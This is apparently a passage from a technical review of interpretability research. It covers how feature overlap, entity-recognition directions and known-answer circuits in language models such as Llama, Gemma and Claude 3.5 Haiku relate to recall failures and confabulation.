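In the fine-tuning experiments, the overlap between new and old subjects predicted how much a model would forget. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap also predicts errors in a model without further training. They studied questions that combine two things a model knows, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used the angle between the model's representations of the two parts to predict whether it would fail on the combined question, without running that question.

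### Compositional interference

A decoder can in principle recover overlapping features exactly, but the guarantee holds only without noise. Lu and colleagues argue that real models decode imperfectly, so they should fail more often when the concepts in a question overlap. They call their measure of this overlap compositional interference:

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, with the sum running over the other concepts j

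Here a₁ to aₙ are the vectors for the n concepts needed to answer the question. For each concept, the formula adds up the absolute values of the cosines between its vector and the others, then divides by n. The score is the largest result.

With two concepts there is only one cosine. If it is 0.6, the score is 0.6/2 = 0.3. Perpendicular concepts score 0 and identical ones score 0.5. If a third concept has cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 with the first two, the first concept has the largest sum, 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.27. Dividing by the number of concepts stops long questions from scoring higher just because they contain more of them.

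The formula ignores the sign of each cosine, although a ReLU can remove negative interference. It also treats all overlap as harmful, although overlap between related features can help a model read them.

Lu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error when a model's reading directions are slightly wrong. Part of this limit is proportional to the spectral norm of the active features' directions, which measures how strongly they can reinforce one another. For two unit vectors, the norm is √(1 + |cos|), which is 1 if they are perpendicular and 1.26 if their cosine is 0.6. Overlap between two concepts can therefore raise this part of the limit by at most 41%. The theory gives a reason to expect more errors when concepts overlap, but no reason to expect a large increase.

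### Small transformers trained on commands

The first tests used SCAN, an artificial language in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands and tested them on others. Training always used 100,000 examples, so each command was repeated more often when there were fewer distinct ones. They represented each word by its average activation across the training commands that contained it.

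| Dimensions | Accuracy, trained on 4% of commands | Correlation of CI with correctness | Accuracy, trained on 8% | Correlation of CI with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | −0.07 | 47% | −0.12 |
| 12 | 70% | −0.28 | 96% | −0.16 |
| 32 | 79% | −0.18 | 96% | −0.17 |
| 64 | 79% | −0.22 | 96% | −0.18 |

The models failed more often on commands with high scores, but the relationship was weak. The strongest correlation, −0.28, explains only about 8% of the variation in whether the model was correct.

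Lu and colleagues had all the training data, so they could compare their score with simpler predictors. The score correlated more strongly with errors than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings. The relationship generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, so command length doesn't explain it. It was weaker for two-concept commands, where some errors, such as jumping three times for "jump twice", seem to come from confusing one instruction with another.

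A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain most of these errors. SCAN commands use only 13 words, so a model with 32 dimensions has room to put them all at right angles, although it must represent other information too. When the model trained on 8% of the commands, widening it from 12 to 64 dimensions left its error rate at about 4%. But training the 64-dimensional model on 8% of the commands instead of 4% cut its error rate from 21% to 4%.

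The researchers also trained many 32-dimensional models on identical data from different random starts and kept the 75 that still made enough errors to study. They used each model's angles to rank the commands by expected difficulty, then tested how well every ranking predicted every model's errors. On average, a model's own ranking predicted its errors better than 41 of the 74 rankings from other models, compared with 37 expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant but small. Accidental overlap should change with the random start, as the interference weights did in Olah and colleagues' networks. Since other models' rankings worked nearly as well, most of the useful information in the angles probably came from the task and the training data.

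### Two-hop questions

Lu and colleagues then tested Llama-3.2-3B on 26 sets of two-hop questions, in which the answer to one question becomes the subject of another. For example, to find the birth year of the author of *1984*, the parts are "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". They ran the model on each part separately and recorded its activations at the part's last token.

They kept only combined questions whose parts the model answered correctly, because otherwise many of the errors would reflect knowledge gaps. For example, a model that doesn't know who wrote *1984* will probably get the author's birth year wrong whatever the angle between its representations. Llama still failed on 78% of the remaining combined questions.

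Lu and colleagues also corrected the raw activations, which formed clusters according to features such as task type and prompt format. Features shared within a cluster can dominate a cosine. For example, if two vectors share a component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1 perpendicular to everything else, their cosine is 9/10, even though the parts that distinguish them don't overlap. They therefore subtracted each cluster's average vector before measuring angles.

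With the correction, the correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.210. Without it, the correlation was +0.178, so questions with more overlap appeared easier. The sign changed because the combinations of clusters differed in both their typical overlap and their difficulty. Within each combination, questions with more overlap tended to produce more errors even before the correction. This check matters because the researchers had identified Llama's clusters by inspecting plots, which can involve subjective judgement.

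Lu and colleagues also report a much stronger correlation of −0.855, which they got by sorting the questions by score, dividing them into groups and comparing the groups' average accuracies. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions. The grouped result shows a steady trend, but the score explains only about 4% of the variation from question to question. The score is therefore more useful for choosing a set of hard questions than for predicting whether the model will get a particular question wrong.

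The results were similar in two other models, with correlations for individual questions of −0.146 in OLMo-7B and −0.207 in Qwen2.5-14B.

### Facts asked in other languages

A model may know a fact in English but fail to produce it in Spanish. Earlier research suggests that models often convert a question in another language into a form shared between languages, look up the answer and translate it back. Lu and colleagues therefore treated "the capital of Spain" and "Spanish" as concepts that the model must combine. They again kept only facts the model could recall when asked in English.

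The researchers took the fact's vector from the English question. They represented a language by a set of perpendicular directions, since a single direction was not enough. Using text samples, they chose the set to cover most of the variation in the model's activations. The score is the average overlap between the fact's vector and these directions.

This sum depends on how the overlap is spread across directions, so it does not measure a simple angle. For the same total overlap, a fact scores ten times as high when the overlap is spread evenly over 100 directions as when it lies along one. The score therefore depends partly on how the researchers represented the language.

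Llama-3.2-3B made more errors on high-scoring facts in all ten languages, with correlations ranging from −0.08 in Chinese to −0.29 in Dutch. Lu and colleagues compared facts only within each language because languages also differ in difficulty for other reasons, such as the amount of training text.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The score predicted errors significantly better than chance in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language. The exceptions were Japanese in Llama-2 and Chinese in Qwen. They suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts directly in Chinese. The angle between the English fact and the Chinese directions would then matter less.

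### Other explanations for the correlation

None of these experiments changed the angle between two concepts to see whether the answer changed, so something else could affect both the angle and the error rate. For example, a model might represent an obscure author less distinctly and also be worse at combining details about that author. The SCAN experiments could control for frequency, but Lu and colleagues did not have comparable counts for Llama's training data.

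The vectors are also an imperfect substitute for features. An activation at the end of a question mixes information about the subject, the relation, the wording and perhaps the answer. The vectors for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" may overlap partly because both contain information about Orwell. The two vectors come from separate runs, so their cosine doesn't directly measure interference while the model answers the combined question.

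The model can also fail to combine facts for reasons other than interference. For example, it might identify Orwell only after the layers that retrieve birth years, too late to look up his. If interference caused the errors, the wrong answers might contain material from one of the parts being combined, as they did in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer transformer. Lu and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether the wrong answers contained such material.

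These errors are recall failures, because Llama can produce the needed answer when someone asks about Orwell directly. They are therefore relevant to mixing at readout. But here the model fails to combine two facts it knows, which is different from making up a fact it doesn't know.

### Steering through unrelated features

Intervening on a feature tests more directly whether overlap affects the output. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small that had different meanings but overlapping directions. They compared meanings using text descriptions of the features, and measured interference as the cosine between the features' directions.

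The researchers then steered the model along one feature and found that its next-token probabilities shifted towards words associated with the other. The shift was generally larger when the features' directions overlapped more, even after the researchers controlled for the remaining similarity in meaning.

At the layer where the researchers intervene, steering along one direction necessarily changes the reading of any direction that isn't orthogonal to it. If the cosine between two directions is 0.4, adding 10 units along one adds 4 units to the reading of the other. The experiment shows that this change can persist through the later layers and affect the output. It doesn't show that features interfere this strongly when a model answers an ordinary question, because the researchers chose the steering strength to produce an effect.

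Another version of the experiment steered along gradients, which show how to change the activations to affect a particular token. The shifts were about ten times as large, but their size depended much less on how far the features overlapped. Steering with the target feature's own gradient even worked less well than steering with the gradients of the unrelated features. Overlap between the features' directions therefore doesn't explain most of the larger effect.

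Gradients associated with feature pairs found in both small models also influenced larger Llama and Gemma models. Gong and colleagues conclude in a summary of the work that superposition is "NOT random". Purely accidental overlap should not recur in independently trained models, so the shared patterns may come from regularities in the training data, even if the connection isn't obvious to a person.

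Gong and colleagues measured changes in token probabilities, not factual accuracy. They also ran a small test on HellaSwag, a set of common-sense sentence completions, to see whether steering harmed general performance. That test doesn't show whether interference makes a model replace a fact it has learned with a false claim.

### Inputs designed to cause errors

Adversarial inputs contain small changes chosen to make a model fail, so researchers can use them to find out how much damage interference can do in the worst case. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied the amount of superposition by making the features more or less common.

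As in *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, except for a dip in vulnerability when features formed opposite pairs. Changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis therefore ran the reverse experiment, training networks to resist adversarial inputs. These networks had less superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the resistant one. Many of the resistant networks were also less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so which features overlap seems to matter as well as how many.

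Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a full-sized model, so they compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but the measure is indirect.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used the angles between features in small classifiers to calculate which input changes should do the most damage. A standard search for harmful changes found nearly the same ones, with average cosines between predicted and found changes of 0.92 to 0.97. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause. *Toy Models of Superposition* is also cautious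 about applying its results to real models, since other theories explain adversarial inputs without superposition.

These experiments, like the earlier attacks on toy networks, are weaker evidence about ordinary inputs. They also used artificial data and images, so they did not measure factual accuracy in language models.

### Making features nearly perpendicular

If interference causes a model's errors, reducing the overlap between its features should prevent some of them. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried to reduce this overlap in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlap between its directions, then inserted it halfway through the model so that all information passing that point had to go through it. They then fine-tuned the model around the autoencoder on math problems.

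The penalty reduced overlap but couldn't remove superposition, because the autoencoder had 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, or about 28 per dimension. Only 20 of them could be active at each token position.

To test whether they could now change one feature without disturbing others, the researchers replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another while the model solved a word problem. Across 3,960 tests, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it. The model's ability to solve the problems did not change significantly.

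Other measures of unwanted changes improved only slightly with the strongest penalty. Weaker penalties gave mixed results and on some measures did worse than no penalty. The relationship between overlap and side effects was therefore less regular than the results for names suggest.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, also changed little as the penalty increased. This is weak evidence against the idea that overlap at this layer caused many of the model's mathematical errors. But the model had adapted to the autoencoder during fine-tuning, and features could still interfere in other layers.

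The main experiments did not measure factual recall. A useful extension would be to collect questions that the model gets wrong but can answer when they are worded differently, fine-tune it with the penalty, and ask the original questions again. If interference had caused the errors, the model should now get some of the questions right. The experiment would also need a control model fine-tuned in the same way but without the penalty, because fine-tuning itself could affect recall.

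### Overlap between true and false statements

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) proposes a connection between superposition and facts a model doesn't know. The method compares a model's activations for pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", finds the main direction along which the pairs differ, and tests whether that direction separates other true and false statements. The measure of success is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

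| Statements given to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Single direction | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of factual statements | 0.792 | 0.854 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini argues that the model represents the truth of a known fact along a clear direction, while the signal for an unknown fact remains spread across many features in superposition. On this view, the overlap between the representations of true and false statements is a sign of superposition.

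"Overlap" in the readout formula refers to the angle between feature directions, but in Vicidomini's result it means that a probe can't fully separate two groups of activations. Interference could make the groups harder to separate, but so could the absence of any difference between them.

The simpler explanation is that the model has no information about whether an unfamiliar statement is true. Suppose it separates true from false as accurately among the statements it recognises as among the common facts, and cannot separate the rest at all. By a rough calculation, it would then get the observed score of 0.792 if it recognised about 60% of the CounterFact statements. It could complete only 32% of them, but recognising a true statement is often easier than producing the answer, and Vicidomini describes the completion test as a lower limit on the model's knowledge.

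There is only weak evidence that a model's representation of truth spreads over more directions when the model lacks knowledge. The full probe scores 0.051 higher than the single direction on common facts and 0.062 higher on CounterFact. Vicidomini reports that this gap shrinks within each model family as factual knowledge increases, but the published figures don't consistently show this. The gap is 0.144 in the Granite model with 26% correct completions and 0.150 in the one with 34%. The gap alone also doesn't show interference, because a full probe can use several directions that don't interfere.

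Vicidomini warns, in discussing logical reasoning, that if a model lacks an ability, measurements of its activations produce noise that researchers can mistake for a distributed representation. The same could happen with facts the model doesn't know. Testing probes separately on facts the model can and can't complete would help check this. If a probe could identify the truth of facts the model can't complete, the model would have some information about them, and superposition might help explain why it didn't use that information. If no probe could, missing knowledge would be the simpler explanation.

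## Entity recognition in Gemma models

The errors in the last section concerned facts that the model could produce when asked directly. When asked about an unfamiliar person, however, the model has no fact to retrieve and could decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal that determines whether a model declines, mainly in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The false-recognition version of the interference claim is that this signal might be wrong when an unfamiliar name overlaps with famous ones.

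### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, a public database. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for attributes of each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels are wrong, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or may be able to give facts about an entity that they didn't ask for.

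They then used sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained on every layer of the base models, the versions that exist before chat training. At the last token of each name, they recorded which SAE directions were active, and gave each direction a score:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

The researchers scored each direction by taking the share of known entities it was active on and subtracting the share of unknown ones, so a direction active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. To find "unknown" directions, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted directions that worked for any kind of entity, so they scored each one separately on players, films, songs and cities, and kept its lowest score. They excluded directions active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. Of the rest, they chose the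 one whose lowest score was highest as the model's "known" direction, and they chose the "unknown" direction in the same way.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked at about layer 9 and then levelled off. The directions that worked for all four types were also in the middle layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern.

One check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" direction should usually be active on these titles and the "known" direction should not.

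| Model | "Unknown" direction active | "Known" direction active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The directions mostly behaved as expected, but in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither one.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the directions only track how predictable the text is, since famous names are also easier to predict from their first few tokens. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between a direction's activity and the probability the model had given to the current token (the largest correlation was 0.067).

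### Steering the chat model

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of each model while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a multiple of one direction to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message.

Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question about each of the four entity types. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding ten random SAE directions at the same strength provided a comparison.

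Adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect in individual cases. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model declined to answer without steering but invented an answer with it. Across all the questions, however, adding the direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama.

The researchers got a much larger drop in refusals by removing the "unknown" direction. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along that direction. This is better evidence than adding a direction, because it blocks a signal that the model produces by itself. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors they changed, which is far outside normal conditions. In one published series of replies, the model's text began to break down at somewhat higher strengths.

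The results suggest that Gemma 2 2B tends to answer unless something marks the name as unknown. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama were similar but weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, tends to decline by default, and recognising a name suppresses that tendency.

### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also traced how the directions affect recall. They copied parts of the model's internal state from a run on a known entity into a run on an unknown one, and measured how far this moved the output towards the known entity's attribute. As in the Michael Jordan example, early attention heads combine the tokens of a name at its last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt. For the player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads promoted words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

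These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at a known name reduced their attention to it, and adding the "known" direction at an unknown name increased it. The researchers compared each effect with those of ten random SAE directions, using much weaker steering than in the refusal experiment. The "known" direction raised attention significantly more than all ten random directions in both Gemma models and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The "unknown" direction lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered attention significantly more than only one of the ten, and the second-best "unknown" direction worked better.

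So the same signal may affect both whether a model answers and how much it retrieves. If a model wrongly treated a known name as unknown, it could fail to recall a fact it had stored. If it treated an unknown name as known, the later heads would attend strongly to a position that held no correct answer, and could copy whatever was there. Ferrando and colleagues did not trace where the content of the invented answers came from.

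### From the base model to the chat model

Directions from the base model control refusals in the chat model, even though developers teach models to decline during chat training. Recognition is already useful in a base model because text about a famous player continues differently from text about an unknown one, and looking up attributes the model doesn't have is pointless. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this training connected the existing recognition signal to refusal.

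The experiments support the idea that the signal existed first and that the chat model still uses it, but they did not track how the connection formed during training. The chat model also makes little use of the signal when asked directly whether it is sure it knows an entity. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted that answer only modestly.

### Graded familiarity in newer models

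A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a famous name from one that a model has barely seen. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (July 2026), Brzezinka tested twelve newer models on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly across ten levels of Wikipedia popularity, and 240 invented ones. A probe read each model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

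The probe separated real from invented names in all four model families. In each family's largest model, a random real name scored as more familiar than a random invented one 86% to 93% of the time. But familiarity rose clearly with popularity only in models trained heavily on Polish. The correlation between familiarity and page views was 0.57 in the Polish model Bielik 11B and 0.09 in Google's Gemma-4-12B. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, so exposure to the names seems to matter more than model size.

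Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Brzezinka examined its refusals using a smaller set of 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Among the well-known athletes, a declined name had a lower familiarity score, based on the model's activations, than an answered name in 95.5% of pairs, but the model declined only seven of these names. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the same score barely predicted refusals.

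Brzezinka then computed a familiarity direction at layer 30 by taking the average activation for well-known athletes and subtracting the average for the others. To steer the model, Brzezinka added or subtracted this direction throughout each answer.

| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Pushed towards familiar (+8) | Pushed towards unfamiliar (−24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
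| Obscure but real | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

When pushed towards familiar, the model wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. The effect grew steadily with the strength of the push in both directions, so familiarity affects refusals even among the obscure and invented names, where natural differences in familiarity had not predicted refusals. The push towards familiar was much more effective than in Gemma 2, but the studies used different models, methods and token positions, so the comparison doesn't show why.

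Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, but they are a coarse control. At the strengths that mattered, they turned the text into nonsense, which could not have contained a proper refusal. Brzezinka also estimated the direction from the same athletes used to test it, and tested steering on only one model and one kind of entity. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusals. Showing that it normally does would require changing only the model's state before the answer begins, using new names.

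### Plausible features in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects false findings about neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can find plausible explanations inside networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a similar false finding from 2009, when researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many areas at once.

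The remedy it proposes is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

In one example, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, far better than chance. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. The words themselves already carry much of the information, and random layers don't destroy it.

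This could matter for recognition because famous and obscure names contain different tokens. In Brzezinka's data, a simple classifier given only short strings of letters, and no activations, scored 0.786 at telling real names from invented ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored higher, at 0.86 to 0.93, but its lead over this classifier is smaller than its lead over guessing.

The use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raises further doubts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary and randomised models and often got similar scores for how easily another model could explain the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept parts of the SAE random rather than the model. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these SAEs scored 0.87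 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features of varying frequency, three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. One of the three was JumpReLU, the design Ferrando and colleagues used.

An SAE direction that works on one data set may also fail on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered from a passage. The best ones were about 80% accurate on the data used to find them. On other data, including questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, some worked well and others did not. One layer had better directions for the celebrity questions, but the search had not selected them.

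Ferrando and colleagues ran several checks that reduce the risk that their directions are artefacts. They chose the directions on one set of entities and tested them on others, required the directions to work for four types of entity, and tried them on new songs. The recognition directions also respond to many different names, whereas Heap and colleagues found that SAE features in random networks tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. The scores also improved over the first nine layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on place names in which random layers made information harder to read, so this improvement probably reflects something the model learned.

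Steering and weight removal are stronger evidence, because refusal is a learned behaviour that a random network doesn't have. Brzezinka also found a direction that controls refusals using only an average difference between activations, so the finding doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Two useful controls remain. Repeating the full search on copies of Gemma with random layers but the original token embeddings would show how much of the separation comes from the names' tokens. The other control is to remove random directions from the weights and check that refusals stay the same.

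### Similar names, thresholds and missing facts

Suppose a model answers when its familiarity reading exceeds a threshold t. If s is the name's own signal and i is interference from overlapping names, it answers when

s + i > t

The model can give a false answer because similar names make i large, because t is too low, or because the name really is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact.

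Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Brzezinka measured the overlap between names, so they did not test the first possibility. As in Gong and colleagues' experiments, steering shows what a shift of a chosen size would do, but not whether interference ever causes a shift that large.

In Brzezinka's units, a push of 1 equals the typical component that a vector as long as the residual stream has along a random direction. Accidental overlap should therefore shift the reading by roughly 1, compared with the push of 8 that ended all refusals about obscure and invented athletes. Accidental overlap could still move a name across the threshold if it was already close. Making a clearly unfamiliar name look familiar would probably take structural overlap, such as a close resemblance to a famous name.

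A name that closely resembles a famous one doesn't always cause a mistake. Ferrando and colleagues' examples of names that activate the "unknown" direction include "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". These are only illustrations, but they show that Gemma can distinguish a famous name from a slightly altered one. The new songs that activated the "known" direction would be a better test of whether overlap causes errors. If it caused these, their titles should be closer to known songs in the model's activations than the titles the model correctly treated as new.

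*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to deliberately testing similar names. The team trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on invented people, varying how strongly a surname predicted attributes such as birthplace. They also taught the models to say "I don't know" about people they had not seen. As surnames became more predictive, the models said "I don't know" less often about unseen people and made more mistakes about people they had learned. Larger models did no better, which would be surprising if a shortage of dimensions caused these failures.

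This result is consistent with structural overlap between the representations of people with the same surname, but Wang and colleagues did not measure that overlap in the activations. The missing refusals also have a simpler possible explanation. If a surname gives the right birthplace nine times out of ten, a model can usually predict a stranger's birthplace without representing that person as a known entity.

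Both steering studies show that the threshold's position matters, because adding to the reading has the same effect as lowering the threshold by the same amount. The threshold also seems to differ between subjects and models. In Brzezinka's larger data set, Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never declined in 1,600 answers each, although a probe could detect familiarity in their activations. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar divide for questions about people, with some models declining often and others always producing a confident biography. A model that never declines will confabulate about unfamiliar people even if its recognition signal contains no interference.

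The best-documented case is a familiar name with a missing fact. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), a separate study of four Bielik models, found that even the smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters gave correct answers in all five samples for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, respectively. This standard was strict, and a cut-off answer could count as wrong. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. In many of the errors, the model identified the athlete correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

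Recognition worked correctly in these cases, so reducing interference in it would not have prevented the errors. The model would need a second signal for whether it knows the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model. One SAE direction, read just before the answer, was more active before a wrong answer than before a correct one 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same direction is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

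## The known-answer circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Steering Gemma showed that a recognition signal can control refusals, but not how the signal gets from a name to the model's answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They also traced how the model, without steering, gave a false answer about a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

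### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features led a model to produce a particular token in reply to a particular prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025, *Circuit Tracing*) train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a large dictionary of features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, of which about 235 are active at each token. The researchers then run the imitation on one prompt, keeping the attention patterns from the real model's run.

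With those patterns fixed, the input to any feature t is a simple sum:

input to t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t, which is negative if s suppresses t. Each term in the sum is an arrow in the graph. The sum also includes correction terms for whatever the imitation gets wrong. Feature t becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold.

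Finally, the researchers delete the parts of the graph that have little effect on the output and manually group features with similar meanings. The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they strengthen or suppress the same features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Claude 3.5 Haiku guesses pickleball when it has to continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without any chat formatting. But when a user asks which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

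The graph for the refusal contains two competing groups of features. One group responds to the topic of sport and pushes the model to name a sport. The other group, the "can't answer" features, pushes it to apologise and has the stronger effect. Much of the input to the "can't answer" features comes directly from features active on chat prompts in general. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the assistant declines by default.

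The "can't answer" features also get input from "unknown name" features. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names both activate the "unknown name" features, so the model seems to treat every name as unknown until something indicates otherwise. The "unknown name" label is partly an interpretation, because *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* notes that these features respond to last names in general and that the researchers labelled them by their role in the circuit.

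Asked for Michael Jordan's sport, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The Jordan features and a general pathway for naming sports both promote the word "basketball". The circuit that permits an answer is therefore partly separate from the one that supplies it. If the model permits an answer about someone whose sport it doesn't know, the general pathway can still produce a sport.

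Lindsey and colleagues caused this error by activating the "known answer" features when the model was asked about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other interventions fit the proposed circuit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, as in the Gemma experiments. The researchers take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

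### The paper by Andrej Karpathy

When a user asked for one paper by Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not help write. When the user asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Claude study, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

Batson's name produced nearly the same pattern as Batkin's. The chat format and two "unknown name" features activated the "can't answer" features, and none of the "known answer" features was active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model made up an answer for Batson too.

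With Karpathy's name, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known" features down far enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. This is stronger evidence than the Batkin experiment because the features that permitted the false answer were active without any intervention.

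An example with invented numbers shows how weak activity in the "known answer" features could be enough to prevent a refusal. Suppose the chat format adds 4 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unknown name adds 2, and the threshold is 1. For Batson the input is 6, so the feature is active. For Jordan, the "known answer" features silence the "unknown name" features and subtract 5, which leaves −1. At 70% of that strength they would subtract 3.5. If the "unknown name" features stayed silent, the input would be 0.5, still too low to activate the "can't answer" feature. In any circuit with a threshold, partial recognition can remove the refusal completely.

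Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says this kind of error occurs when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit Karpathy, since the model credited him with a paper from the right field. It apparently lacked a reliable link between Karpathy and the titles of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. It may only make a plausible guess based on who the question is about.

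### Whether the Karpathy error is interference

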